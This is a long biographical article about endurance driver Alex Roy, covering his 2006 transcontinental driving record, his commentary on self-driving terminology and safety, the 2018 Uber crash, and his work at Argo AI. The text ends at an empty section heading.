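# Alex Roy: from coast-to-coast driving record to commentator on self-driving cars

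## The 2006 coast-to-coast record and The Driver

Alex Roy (born 1971) is an American endurance driver, writer and investor who became a prominent critic of the self-driving car industry before joining it. He became known for illegal driving through a timed lap of Manhattan in 2001, costumed appearances in road rallies from 2003, and a 2006 drive from New York to the Los Angeles area in 31 hours and 4 minutes. His memoir, *The Driver*, came out in 2007. Between 2015 and 2017 he set further cross-country records in electric cars, with software doing most of the driving on some of the trips. He wrote columns for the car site The Drive and in 2018 launched the Human Driving Association, which campaigns for private car ownership and human control over automated vehicles. From January 2019 to December 2022 he was Director of Special Operations at Argo AI, a developer of self-driving cars. He co-founded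 an advisory firm, Johnson & Roy, in January 2023 and an investment firm, New Industry Venture Capital, in May 2024.

Roy's later career depends on the difference between driver assistance and driverless operation. Driver assistance is software that steers, brakes and accelerates while a person in the driver's seat watches the road and stays ready to take over. A driverless vehicle needs no one on board to watch the road, though it usually works only within a limited area. The engineering body SAE grades automation from 0 to 5. At level 0, as in Roy's 2006 car, a person does all the driving. Level 1 software controls either steering or speed, and level 2 software controls both, under constant supervision. At level 3 the car drives itself in certain conditions, but the person must take over when the system signals. Level 4 is driverless within set limits, such as one part of a city, and level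 5 would be driverless everywhere.

### The Cannonball tradition

A Cannonball run is an unofficial, illegal timed drive across the United States between New York and the Los Angeles area, with stops only for fuel or charging. The name comes from Erwin "Cannon Ball" Baker, who began making sponsored long-distance drives in 1915, when he drove a Stutz Bearcat from San Diego to New York in a little over eleven days. By 1933, before the interstate highways existed, he had driven from New York to Los Angeles in 53 hours and 30 minutes.

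Brock Yates, a writer at the magazine *Car and Driver*, revived the idea in May 1971. He and three companions crossed in a Dodge van in 40 hours and 51 minutes, partly to celebrate the interstates and partly to protest against stricter traffic laws. He then organized it as a race four more times, and Dave Heinz and Dave Yarborough won the last one, in 1979, in 32 hours and 51 minutes. A more secretive race called the US Express took over. In its final running, in 1983, David Diem and Doug Turner drove a Ferrari 308 across in 32 hours and 7 minutes. Nobody officially confirmed that time, but it stood for 23 years. Roy learned of it from Cory Welles, a filmmaker working on a documentary about it, and set out to beat it.

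### Three attempts

Roy and his childhood friend Jon Goodrich made a practice run in December 2005 in Roy's BMW M5. They finished in 34 hours and 46 minutes, more than two and a half hours too slow. Roy added a spotter plane for the second attempt, in April 2006, but the car broke down in Oklahoma. Roy has blamed the fuel pump, while *The Other Side Of The Wind*, a Jalopnik article by the journalist who waited at the finish of the later run, attributes the breakdown to a clogged fuel filter. Goodrich then dropped out, and Roy replaced him with David Maher, a New York banker with long experience on race tracks who had been Roy's rally partner in 2003.

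Most of the work on the third attempt was planning. Jalopnik's *Alex Roy's Transcontinental Run* (2007) put the cost of the multi-year effort at more than $150,000. Roy picked the Columbus Day weekend because he expected light traffic. Another childhood friend, Paul Weismann, flew ahead in a Cessna. The car carried two night-vision monitors, four GPS units and an extra 20-gallon fuel tank in the trunk, according to ABA Journal's *Speedster Crosses US at 90 mph, No Tickets*, and the two men in the car rehearsed their six stops so that one refueled while the other ran to the bathroom.

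The attention to stops makes sense because a car at 90 mph covers a mile and a half every minute, and the driver has to make up each minute spent at a pump. Driving faster to do that burns more fuel and brings the next stop closer. The more serious rally drivers knew this, and Jalopnik noted that many of them would rather cruise at 90 than at 130.

Roy and Maher left a car club in Lower Manhattan at 9:26 p.m. on October 7, 2006. Because of an early fuel stop, Roy was driving when they reached Oklahoma, where he had sworn after April never to drive again. Police there took an interest in the car, but with help from the plane, the two reached Texas without being pulled over. Maher was a much faster driver than Roy, but on his next stint he began to hallucinate and slowed down until they could change seats. Roy drove the final stretch, averaging 99 mph over the last 54 miles. He reached Santa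 Monica Pier at 1:30 a.m. on October 9 with one headlight out and announced, "I'm never driving again." A group of bored police officers at the pier did not know what the car had been doing.

The figures are consistent. Half past one in California is half past four in New York, 31 hours and 4 minutes after the start. Covering 2,795 miles in that time gives an average of 90 mph. The car was stopped for about 31 minutes in all, so it averaged about 91.5 mph while moving. Its top speed was close to 160 mph.

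### The evidence for 31:04

Guinness would not certify an illegal act, as the car blog Jalopnik pointed out in *Alex Roy Reveals Transcontinental Run, Claims Record* (2007), so Roy had to assemble his own proof. He punched a time clock in New York. Lelaine Lau, one of his helpers, then flew the clock to California, and Maher punched the card again at the pier. Jalopnik had one witness at the start and another at the finish. Roy also had toll and fuel receipts, GPS records and time-coded video, and Welles filmed from the back seat.

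No single piece of this evidence would prove much. Witnesses at the start and finish, for instance, could not rule out that the drivers had flown and used a second BMW. The receipts, tracking data and hours of video cover the country in between, and faking all of them consistently would have been harder than making the drive. But nobody involved was a disinterested auditor, which weakens the evidence. Jalopnik had agreed to keep the secret and got a story out of it, and Welles needed an ending for her film.

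That film, *32 Hours 7 Minutes*, spent years in legal trouble, as Jalopnik's *Apex* recounted. A re-cut version, *APEX: The Secret Race Across America*, premiered on NBC Sports on October 20, 2019, according to Hooniverse's *Alex Roy's record run documentary "Apex" finally set for release*. The credits in Apple TV's *Apex* (2019) list Roy among the producers and J.F. Musial, a member of his 2006 team, as director. Film Threat's *APEX* credits Mike Spinelli, Jalopnik's witness at the start of the run, as writer. The documentary is therefore the participants' own account of the run, and it adds footage but no independent verification.

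Later crossings are better evidence that Roy's time of 31:04 was achievable. In October 2013, a driver who asked to stay anonymous crossed in 31 hours and 17 minutes, and within days a different team beat Roy's time by more than two hours.

### A year of silence, then a book

Roy publicly announced the record on October 15, 2007. The date comes from GTspirit's *Alex Roy breaks transcontinental record* (2007), which refers to that morning's news. The late announcement is why sources disagree about the year of the drive. Hooniverse, for example, dates the drive to 2007, which is the year of the announcement.

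According to Gizmodo's *Man Drives From NY to LA in 31 hours and 4 minutes*, published at the time, Roy had to wait to announce the record until the statute of limitations had run out in every state he had crossed. That was probably only part of the reason. A spokesman for the Ohio State Highway Patrol told *The New York Times* that a speeding ticket needs an officer as a witness and that the time limit is six months, according to ABA Journal. Other states may allow longer. But the announcement came in the same week that HarperCollins published *The Driver*, and the publisher very likely had a view on the timing. *Wired* ran a long article by Charles Graeber that month, and *The New York Times* published a report by David Shaftel two days after the announcement.

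*The Driver* is a memoir of roughly a decade of road racing, with the record as its climax. It begins with Roy's father, who hinted on his deathbed about the Cannonball races of the 1970s. Penguin's *The Driver* page describes the book as a search for "The Driver", the anonymous organizer of the ultimate car race. The book covers the Manhattan lap of September 10, 2001, when Roy circled the island in about 27 minutes and committed 151 moving violations by his own count. It also covers the Gumball 3000 and the Bullrun, rallies for owners of expensive cars. Roy entered them as "Team Polizei", dressed as a German policeman, after asking his lawyer whether he could get away with it.

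Reviewers mostly enjoyed the book, though much of the surviving praise comes from people selling it. The bookseller Powell's quotes a starred review in *Booklist*, which admired Roy's pacing and sense of character, and a line from the *Los Angeles Times* calling the book a "joy ride". txGarage's *THE REVIEW* called it a "high-speed page turner". But Jack Baruth wrote in The Truth About Cars' *NY to LA. 26 Hours. 28 Minutes* (2015) that he had reviewed it "somewhat negatively". Open Road Media's promotional page for *The Driver* mistakenly gives Roy's record as 32:07, which is the time he beat.

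### The route and the risk

Roy's silence about his run led to the first dispute. In May 2007 Richard Rawlings and Dennis Collins, rivals from the rally circuit, drove a Ferrari 550 from Manhattan to Redondo Beach and claimed a time of 31 hours and 59 minutes. They could not have known that Roy had already gone faster. Jalopnik knew, since its own people had witnessed Roy's run seven months earlier, but it did not mention that run in its article *Did Rawlings And Collins Break The Transcontinental Record?*

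That article explains why these times are hard to compare. The 1979 race started in Darien, Connecticut, so the drivers avoided the slow trip out of Manhattan and saved perhaps 15 to 25 minutes. The 1983 race ended in Newport Beach, well south of the usual finish. When Roy's time came out, Rawlings objected to it, telling *The New York Times* that Roy "didn't stick to the route", a complaint that Doug DeMuro revisited in 2013 in Jalopnik's *Meet The Guy Who Drove Across The U.S*. Roy answered that the route had changed almost every year and that the only rule was total time from point to point.

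Distance divided by time gives a fairer comparison:

| Year | Drivers | Miles | Time | Average (mph) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1979 | Heinz, Yarborough | 2,855 | 32:51 | 86.9 |
| 1983 | Diem, Turner | 2,871.7 | 32:07 | 89.4 |
| 2006 | Roy, Maher | 2,795 | 31:04 | 90.0 |
| 2007 | Rawlings, Collins | 2,811 | 31:59 | 87.9 |

Rawlings was right that Roy drove the shortest distance of the four, but that doesn't support his own claim. At Roy's average speed, the 2,811 miles to Redondo Beach would have taken about 31 hours and 15 minutes, still 44 minutes less than the Ferrari took. Over the longer route Diem and Turner drove for the 1983 record, Roy would have needed about 31 hours and 55 minutes, which cuts his winning margin from 63 minutes to 12. Roy and Maher understood this beforehand, and thought they had to win by at least an hour to put the record beyond argument. Roy estimated that one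 speeding ticket would take 15 minutes, so a single traffic stop would have left him slower than the 1983 pair over the same distance.

Yates took no side, because he recognized no records at all. He had stopped sanctioning races out of fear that somebody would die.

Ray Wert, Jalopnik's editor, made a fuller case against such record attempts in *Why The Transcontinental Driving Record Should Die*, which ran alongside the site's celebration of the run. He argued that the record had meant something in the 1970s, when the highways were nearly empty at night. Since then, the suburbs had spread, and freight mileage had grown by 82 percent between 1980 and 2000, with hardly any new roads. In his view, other people on the road do not expect a car to pass at such speeds and never agreed to share the danger. He suggested that anyone who wants to prove their endurance can enter a 24-hour race on a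 track.

In his defense, Roy said he had chosen a holiday weekend partly for safety, and that he and Maher had avoided reckless moves such as tailgating. He also discouraged anyone from trying to beat his record. Spinelli disliked most road rallies, but he thought the drivers around Roy were unusually disciplined and had enough track experience to be safer at speed than a novice.

But this defense addresses the size of the risk, while Wert's main objection was about who bears it. Even on the size of the risk, the defense looks weak. Driving near 160 mph on a public highway is reckless by all but a narrow definition, and one of the two drivers was hallucinating on the second day, according to Jalopnik's sympathetic account. Planning can reduce the traffic they meet, but it can't do much about fatigue when the aim is not to stop. Publishing a thrilling book about how he did it also seems an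 odd choice for Roy if he wants no imitators.

### Faster times

Others tried to beat the record anyway, and by 2013 Roy was hearing of five to seven attempts a year, none of them close. He wrote in Jalopnik's *The Future Is Back* that he had known since the day he and Maher set the record that he would eventually lose it.

Ed Bolian, who sold Lamborghinis in Atlanta and had asked Roy for advice, took the record in October 2013. He and Dave Black took turns driving a 2004 Mercedes-Benz CL55, with Dan Huang as lookout, and covered 2,813.7 miles in 28 hours and 50 minutes, an average of 98 mph. Yates had written in 2002 that thirty hours "borders on the impossible". Bolian's main advantage was his car's 67-gallon fuel capacity, which meant he needed only three stops. His proof was a 218-page log from a GPS tracking company, more precise than a punched card, and he went public less than three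 weeks after the run. The run nearly bore out Wert's warning when, near the end, a truck cut in front of the car and two of its wheels left the pavement.

On April 1, 2015, Roy claimed to have retaken the record with a time of 26 hours and 28 minutes. The claim was a hoax aimed at the lack of fact-checking in online media, and he admitted it the next day in a post about "the decline of journalism", as quoted by The Daily Beast. The hoax was risky because his real record depends on people trusting his evidence.

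Real drivers took five more years to beat the invented time. Arne Toman and Doug Tabbutt, with Berkeley Chadwick as spotter, crossed in 27 hours and 25 minutes in November 2019. The pandemic then emptied the roads, and another team finished in 26 hours and 38 minutes in April 2020, which fits Wert's argument about congestion. That June, a man claimed a solo run of 25 hours and 55 minutes, but *Road & Track* magazine concluded that his evidence was doctored. As of 2026, the accepted record for human drivers is still 25 hours and 39 minutes, which Toman, Tabbutt and Dunadel Daryoush set in May 2020 in a modified Audi S6. They were nearly five and a half hours faster than Roy and Maher.

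## Columns for The Drive and the Human Driving Association

Roy became interested in automated driving in 2015, when he crossed the country in a Tesla whose Autopilot driver-assistance software did much of the driving. In a November 2025 podcast that Car Curious transcribed, he recalled that he had assumed such software could never succeed until the trip persuaded him that someday it would. By December 2015 he was writing about the subject for The Drive. One column discussed how car companies could survive the "self-driving apocalypse", and another, five days later, dismissed California's rules on self-driving.

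Roy was editor-at-large of The Drive. His speaker biography for the FAV Summit, an industry conference, calls him a co-founder of the site, and so did the host who introduced him on the 2025 podcast. The biography on The Drive's author page doesn't, although it lists him as the founder of another company, Noho Sound. He wrote for the site in its early months, which may be all that "co-founder" means. He also hosted the Autonocast, a podcast about automated vehicles, with co-hosts including the journalists Ed Niedermeyer and Kirsten Korosec.

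### The quarrel with the SAE levels

Roy's most persistent complaint was about the words used to describe automated driving. In *How the Language of Self-Driving Is Killing Us* (2018), he argued that carmakers, investors and reporters all used "autonomous", "driverless" and "self-driving" to mean whatever suited them, and that people were dying because they misunderstood what their cars could do. In *The Right Path to Autonomy*, he wrote that journalists damage the case for self-driving cars whenever they use "self-driving" in a headline about a car that needs supervision. His usual example was Autopilot, a level 2 system that he complained the press often portrayed as level 4.

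Roy put much of the blame on the SAE levels, which don't specify where self-driving begins. He argued that a single grade for a whole vehicle means little because the same car may be level 2 on one road and level 4 on another, a point he took from the investor Benedict Evans. A developer told him that crash investigators had once asked what level a test car was. The developer had no simple answer, because the car was level 2 or 3 under human supervision and was meant to reach level 4 later. Roy also objected that the scale runs from human control to machine control, with no place for software that protects drivers from their own mistakes without replacing them.

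Much of this builds on the technologist Brad Templeton. In *NHTSA/SAE's "levels" of robocars may be contributing to highway deaths*, he objected to defining a vehicle by what the human in it does. Templeton saw a "possible minor role" for the levels in the deaths involving Autopilot, but Roy wrote that of course they had a role.

He gave no evidence for that, and his own claim that no carmaker wanted to define its cars by SAE level counts against it. If he was right about carmakers, few buyers can have learned what to expect of Autopilot from the scale, and the name "Autopilot" is a much more likely cause. SAE doesn't encourage loose terminology either. The standards body ANSI notes in *SAE Levels of Driving Automation* that people aren't really supposed to call these vehicles "self-driving cars".

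In his next column, *The Language of Self-Driving Cars Is Dangerous*, Roy proposed replacing the levels with two categories. "Human-assisted systems" would cover everything that needs a person, and that person would be responsible at all times. "Geotonomous" vehicles would drive themselves within a mapped area, much as a phone works only where there is coverage. The law would require the provider to disclose the map and accept full liability. Roy wanted to ban level 3 cars that met only the existing definition, because that definition does not require a safe way of handing control back to the driver.

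This is an improvement for car buyers, who mostly need to know who is responsible and where the system works. It would be less useful to a regulator, because it would put ordinary cruise control in the same category as a system that steers for an hour at a time, though the second gives the driver far more opportunity to stop paying attention. Roy would have separated them only by grading their convenience (Cadillac's Super Cruise got a B and Autopilot a B-minus), reasoning that any system that needs a human is only as safe as the human.

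### Series and parallel automation

Roy calls automation "series" when the software and the driver take turns driving. Suppose a car is steering itself down a highway and comes to roadworks that its software can't handle. The driver has to notice, work out what is happening and take the wheel within seconds, after perhaps an hour of doing nothing. With "parallel" automation, the driver never stops driving. If she starts to steer into a lane where the blind-spot sensor has detected a truck, the car prevents the lane change.

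The idea comes from airliners. In *The Biggest Opportunity Everyone Is Missing In Self-Driving Cars*, Roy explained that an Airbus will not exceed certain angles of bank and pitch whatever the pilot does with the controls, while a Boeing will, but the pilot feels the controls push back. He wanted carmakers to build the equivalent from parts they already had or were developing, such as radar, cameras and detailed maps. He also wanted mandatory driver monitoring, with limits on how long drivers could take their hands off the wheel.

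Roy opposes series automation because he thinks it makes drivers worse. The more the software does, the less practice they get, and each improvement leads them to trust it further, so they are badly prepared for the rare moments when they must take over. This argument is plausible, but his evidence from the road was weak. He cited a recent spike in American road deaths as a sign of declining skills, while also saying that the decline had come well before automation's rise.

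He also changed his mind about how safe these systems were. In the same column he accepted that they were safer than the average driver while switched on, and called selling them "a moral imperative". In his later manifesto he wrote that they had no demonstrable safety benefit, without explaining the change.

Parallel automation has its own difficulty, because software that overrules the driver has to correctly tell a mistake from a necessary maneuver. The Toyota Research Institute developed a parallel system, Guardian, alongside Chauffeur, a system that replaces the driver, and ran both on the same sensors and cameras. In Mobility Engineering Technology's *As Early Autonomy Questions Roil the Industry, Toyota Hews to Driver-Enhancement Philosophy*, Toyota's Ryan Eustice compared Guardian to a fighter jet's flight controls but conceded that the problem is much harder on the ground. Engineers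 can calculate most of an aircraft's limits in advance, but whether a sharp swerve is a mistake or the only way to miss a child depends on what is in the road.

An uncrashable car needs much of the same perception and prediction as a driverless car, so Roy was probably too optimistic that carmakers could sell one while they waited for level 4. His argument works better for modest forms of parallel automation, such as automatic emergency braking, which already existed.

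### The Human Driving Manifesto

Roy turned these views into a twelve-point political program in *This Is the Human Driving Manifesto*, which The Drive published in March 2018, the same month an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in Arizona. He wanted stricter licensing, with periodic retesting, and a public definition of "safe" that manufacturers would have to meet with published data. Every vehicle would have a steering wheel and parallel automation to stop the driver from making mistakes. Connected services would be opt-in. He also asked for due process in traffic cases and an end to arbitrary stops, which is reasonable, though it would also suit him given his history of speeding. The last point is a constitutional amendment creating a right to drive.

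This fits poorly with the manifesto's subtitle, which begins "Driving is a privilege, not a right." Roy could mean that driving is only a privilege today and ought to become a right. But he also wanted bad drivers to lose their licenses ("Abuse it, lose it"), and a constitutional right would give every driver who failed a retest an argument to make in court. He seems to want protection against a general ban on human driving. An ordinary law could provide that, though a later legislature could repeal it.

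The steering-wheel demand would have a more immediate drawback, because it would keep purpose-built robotaxis such as Zoox's, which have no driver's seat, off the road however safe they were. It also conflicts with Roy's proposal two months later that geotonomous vehicles should not have usable steering wheels until there was a safe way to hand over control. Together, the two rules would ban every driverless vehicle, including those whose passengers never need to drive, until someone solved the handover problem. By November 2025 he had softened this into a prediction that vehicles would be driverless in some areas and would offer strong protection against crashes when a person drove them elsewhere.

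The demand for published data has held up much better, though its value depends a lot on which data companies publish. California makes companies report disengagements, the moments when a test car's automated system stops driving. In one year's reports, Waymo, formerly Google's self-driving car project, improved from 5,600 miles per disengagement to 11,000. Templeton called this a "messy statistic" in *What do California disengagement reports tell us?*. Companies report different events, and safety drivers learn to take over whenever they feel uncomfortable. Some roads are also harder than others, so a company could improve its figure just by testing on easier streets.

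### Robin Chase and the association

According to M. R. O'Connor's *New Yorker* article, which UnHerd (2019) quoted, Roy founded the Human Driving Association after reading a manifesto by Robin Chase, a co-founder of the car-sharing company Zipcar. In 2017, Chase had initiated the Shared Mobility Principles for Livable Cities, ten principles for urban transport. Under the tenth, self-driving vehicles in dense urban areas should operate only in shared fleets.

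This restricts privately owned self-driving cars only in dense cities, and it does not ban human driving. In slides from one talk, Chase leaves room for personal self-driving cars outside those cities.

Chase's main concern was street space. ITDP's *Shared Mobility Principles for Livable Cities* (2017) describes her "heaven or hell" scenario. In heaven, people share all the automated vehicles and congestion falls, while in hell, robotaxis and deliveries fill the streets and cause gridlock. Chase told the journalist Andrew Stone, in *Robin Chase interview* (2018), that cities had spent a century making private cars the cheapest and most convenient way to travel, and that their drivers did not pay their fair share. She wanted charges based on a vehicle's size, its emissions and the time of day. People could still drive into the center at rush hour, but they would "pay a lot for that".

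The two do disagree here, because Roy's ninth point calls for free and open access to all roads regardless of income. He was right to worry about income, since a flat charge hurts a cleaner with an early shift more than a banker. But Chase has the better argument about crowded city streets, because free access to a street that is already full isn't worth much, and Roy's manifesto never mentions congestion.

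UnHerd's columnist had earlier predicted that some people would cling to their steering wheels as Charlton Heston had to his gun, and now presented Roy as the leader of "the human resistance". Roy had little organized support. He invited readers to join a mailing list and follow the association on social media, and he called for an organization to lobby for human driving. The Drive filed four articles under the association's name: two about Roy's job at Argo AI, one about how he crashed his Ford in the company's garage, and a holiday gift guide. There is no obvious trace of a bill, lawsuit or lobbying campaign by the association, which appears to be inactive in 2026.

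Roy may also have come to see less need for it. In *The Right Path to Autonomy* he had no doubt that people would one day stop driving on public roads, though not for at least 50 years. He later told Euronews (2023) that human driving would never disappear.

### Waymo's safety record

Roy wrote in the manifesto that there was "little evidence" that self-driving cars were safer than humans. He was right in March 2018, when there was no large record of cars driving with nobody at the wheel. Waymo did not open its robotaxi service to the public until 2020.

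Waymo's figures now cover more than 270 million driverless miles in Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco, through June 2026. Compared with human benchmarks, its vehicles had 82 percent fewer crashes that caused an injury and 95 percent fewer that caused a serious injury or death, regardless of who was at fault. Waymo (2026) had reported nearly the same reductions, 82 and 94 percent, after 220 million miles. In an earlier journal study of 56.7 million miles, Waymo reported 96 percent fewer injury crashes at intersections and 92 percent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians.

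These are a company's figures about its own product, so an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety is important. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with 222 billion miles driven by humans in the same urban areas and years, excluding freeways.

Their main problem was that people don't report many of their crashes to the police, while companies had to report even trivial contact to the federal government. The three researchers therefore read the crash reports and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Of 736 crashes across all companies, 159 met that test or might have, and 64 of those involved a driverless Waymo. Waymo's rate was 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68 percent lower than the human rate of 4.06, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 60 to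 75 percent. The injury crash rate was 81 percent lower.

The advantage varied by city. Waymo's crash rate was 76 percent lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35 percent lower in San Francisco, and it was 3 percent higher in Austin, based on just two crashes. The injury figure also somewhat overstates Waymo's advantage, because nearly half of its vehicles in these crashes had nobody inside. Empty vehicles can't explain the whole gap, though, because doubling Waymo's injury crashes, a larger correction than the occupancy figures suggest, would still leave its rate about 62 percent below the human one.

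Deaths are harder to judge. Waymo had no fatal crashes in the study, but at the human rate it would have had only about one in 50 million miles, so this is very weak evidence that it has fewer fatal crashes than human drivers. The human benchmark also includes drunk and distracted drivers, which makes it an easier standard than a sober, attentive driver. Teoh and colleagues caution that beating it does not make a vehicle "safe".

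Not everyone accepts the broader conclusion. In *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?*, Zipper (2026) answered "We Don't Know" and complained of "wide-eyed boosters". Quartz (2026) reported analysts' objection that the cars travel only on pre-mapped urban roads. Zipper's doubt is reasonable for the industry as a whole, because Waymo's competitors do not publish the mileage that researchers need to calculate a crash rate (Axios, *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot*, 2026). For Waymo, however, there is strong evidence that its cars crash less than human drivers in the places where they operate, and Roy's 2018 claim is out of date.

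Roy seems to agree, at least in part. In November 2025 he praised Waymo for publishing so much safety data, though he thought the average person probably couldn't understand it, and he criticized Tesla for not being transparent. He also thought people held automated vehicles to unrealistically high standards. But in 2018 he had written that human freedom must come first even if the cars proved safer, so better crash statistics would not have settled the argument he was making then.

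### Roy's Razor

On the same podcast, which Fred Fishkin hosts with the Princeton engineer Alain Kornhauser, Roy offered a simpler test of what counts as self-driving, which he calls Roy's Razor. A vehicle passes if the user can fall asleep in the back seat while it is operating. Other people have also used sleep as a rule of thumb, and it isn't clear when Roy first put his name to it.

He also called the SAE levels a "disaster" again and suggested labels close to his 2018 categories. He would call a vehicle that needs a driver "human driven" or "assisted", and one that is driverless in some places "geotonomous", with a map on the door to show where. The table applies all three schemes to Roy's own examples. The Tesla in the table is running Full Self-Driving (Supervised), Tesla's current driver-assistance software.

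| Vehicle | Can the user sleep in the back? | SAE level | Roy's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo robotaxi | Yes | 4 | Geotonomous |
| Tesla with FSD (Supervised) | No | 2 | Assisted |
| Taxi with a human driver | Yes | 0 to 2 | Human driven or assisted |
| Horse cart with someone else driving | Yes | None | Human driven |

The razor works well on the Tesla, because an owner who wonders whether "Full Self-Driving" means what it seems to mean gets a clear no without learning six levels. It also corrects Roy's overly strict definition from 2018, when he wanted to reserve "self-driving" for cars that could drive in all the ways a human can, which would have excluded every Waymo.

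But a chauffeured taxi counts as self-driving under the razor, and Roy accepts this. He even cited signs at Indian taxi stands that advertise "self-driving cars". (In India, "self-drive" normally means a rental car that the customer drives, which would fail his test.) Yet his own label for the same taxi is "human driven". The razor is about the passenger's experience, while the labels depend on who does the driving, so they conflict whenever someone other than the passenger drives. A robotaxi with a safety driver would also pass the razor, since the passenger could sleep in the back while an employee watched the road. Roy could fix this by asking whether everyone in the vehicle can sleep.

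Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* avoids the problem with a simple rule that a person is still driving if the vehicle's design requires them to pay attention. By that rule, the Tesla owner and the cabbie are driving, and nobody in the Waymo is.

Even a corrected razor would reveal little about safety. People can fall asleep in a Tesla or in a taxi with a drunk driver, so "can" has to mean something like "can safely", and determining that requires crash data. The razor also doesn't show where a vehicle works. Roy himself pointed out that a human-driven Jeep Wrangler can go to more places than a robotaxi. To find out where a vehicle can go, a buyer would still need Roy's map on the door.

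## Four years at Argo AI and the No Parking podcast

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo XC90, had a safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who was supposed to take over if the software erred. Four days later Roy published a furious column about the crash. By his account, the column led to a job offer from Uber and then to a job at a rival, Argo AI.

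### Roy's theory of the crash

Roy's first reaction had been milder. In a column the day before, he complained that Americans tolerate about 100 deaths a day from human drivers but not one from a machine. After the Tempe police released video from the car, Roy admitted in *Disgraceful Dashcam Video Proves Uber Is the Theranos of Self-Driving* (2018) that he had been wrong to give Uber the benefit of the doubt. He blamed the many people who had approved "a series of decisions, with cascading and terrible consequences". He asked whether Uber had switched off the Volvo's own automatic braking, whether anyone reviewed the footage of its safety drivers, and why there was no second person in the car.

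The NTSB, the federal agency that investigates major transport accidents, answered those questions 20 months later in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software first classified her as a vehicle, then switched between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. At each switch it discarded her earlier positions, so it never determined that she was crossing the road. It also could not predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk.

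The software detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact, but Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking hard, in case of a false alarm. By then it was too late to avoid the crash, and Uber had designed the system to brake hard only if that could prevent a collision. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

Uber had also removed several protections that might have saved her:

- It disabled the Volvo's automatic braking during tests, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash with its braking on. The car missed Herzberg in 17 and slowed to under 10 mph in the other three.
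- About five months before the crash, it cut the crew from two people to one so that it could run more cars.
- It rarely checked the video of its safety drivers, although it had caught 18 of them breaking its phone policy in less than a year. Vasquez was streaming a television show and spent nearly a third of the trip looking down.
- It had no safety division and no dedicated safety manager.

This is close to what Roy had described. NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt called the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions", according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car* (2019). Roy had also blamed Arizona, and the NTSB listed the state's weak oversight as a contributing factor. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reported that Arizona's committee on self-driving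 vehicles met only twice.

The NTSB gave more weight to Vasquez's role than Roy did. It named her distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing factor, along with Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react in time. But the NTSB also concluded that people are very poor at watching for failures in automation, and get worse as the automation improves. Roy uses the same argument against series automation, and it makes Uber's decision to have one person monitor the car alone look worse.

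His technical guesses were less accurate. He wondered whether the sensors had failed, recommended thermal cameras, and passed on a lawyer's suggestion that the car might have chosen to hit Herzberg to protect its driver. In fact, the sensors tracked her until the impact, but the software misinterpreted their data.

By November 2025, Roy was saying on a podcast that the crash "wasn't a technical problem", which goes too far. When Uber reran the crash with software from six months later, the car braked more than four seconds before the point of impact and avoided her. Roy could reply that people decided to put the earlier software on the road. But every technical fault can be traced to someone's decision in that way, so the theory is useful only when applied to particular decisions, such as removing the second crew member.

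Roy had also called for prosecutions. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber, and in 2020 they charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. Safety advocates objected that only she was being held accountable, according to Streetsblog's *Human Driver of ‘Driverless’ Car Charged in 2018 Ped Death* (2020). She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of probation.

### Two accounts of how Argo hired him

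Roy told the story of his hiring in *Driving hands-free across America*, a 2026 podcast episode from FISITA, an international body of automotive engineers. Uber contacted him immediately after the column, invited him to Pittsburgh and offered him a job. He turned it down because he thought the company's problems were cultural. Argo's headquarters were across the street, and Roy had interviewed its chief executive, Bryan Salesky, for the Autonocast and liked him. Salesky asked how he would protect a company of Argo's size from the kind of decisions that had led to the crash. Roy wrote a list, and Salesky made that list Roy's job. Roy would report directly to Salesky, separately from the teams already working on the same question.

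Roy gave a different account at the time, in *Why I'm Joining Argo AI* (2019). Salesky asks Roy what he wants, and after a long speech Roy says he just wants the technology to work. He refuses to do communications work and asks to keep the Human Driving Association, which Salesky accepts if Roy will "cut out the silly stuff". The scene ends with Salesky walking to a whiteboard to explain what he has in mind. Roy wrote that his duties had to remain secret.

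The two accounts are compatible, since the list could easily have come up at the whiteboard or in an earlier conversation. But in 2019 Roy mentioned neither the list nor Uber's offer, and the later version is a neater story, in which his criticism leads straight to a job preventing the next crash. FISITA's host gave that version some support by introducing Roy as someone Salesky had wanted for his independent and critical eye, though the host was a friendly source who had also done some work for Argo.

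### What Argo was, and what Roy did there

Salesky and Peter Rander founded Argo in 2016. According to Podpage's *Bryan Salesky*, Salesky had led the software team for Carnegie Mellon's winning entry in the 2007 DARPA Urban Challenge, a government-run race for driverless vehicles, and had joined Google's self-driving project in 2011. Argo was developing level 4 technology for businesses such as taxi and delivery services. Ford committed $1 billion to the company in 2017, and Volkswagen later became its other main backer. By Roy's count, Argo raised almost $4 billion in total.

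As Director of Special Operations, Roy was partly an internal critic and partly a scout. He first visited Scottsdale, Arizona, where he now lives, to study the cars that Waymo and General Motors' subsidiary Cruise were running in the area. He also helped recruit test specialists, who rode in Argo's cars to supervise them and record how they drove. In The Rideshare Guy's *Alex Roy on What it Takes to be an AV Test Specialist*, he pitched the job to Uber and delivery drivers because they were used to handling information in a moving car. The jobs were full-time, with benefits, in cities from Miami to Munich. Each car would carry two specialists, a safeguard that Uber had dropped before the Tempe crash. Roy told FISITA that he had failed Argo's safety-driver training himself.

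It's hard to say how much difference he made, because Argo never published his list and nobody has publicly identified a decision he changed. Reporting directly to the chief executive is a sensible arrangement for an internal critic, since managers under pressure to meet a deadline can't bury the criticism, but it works only if the chief executive wants to hear it.

### No Parking

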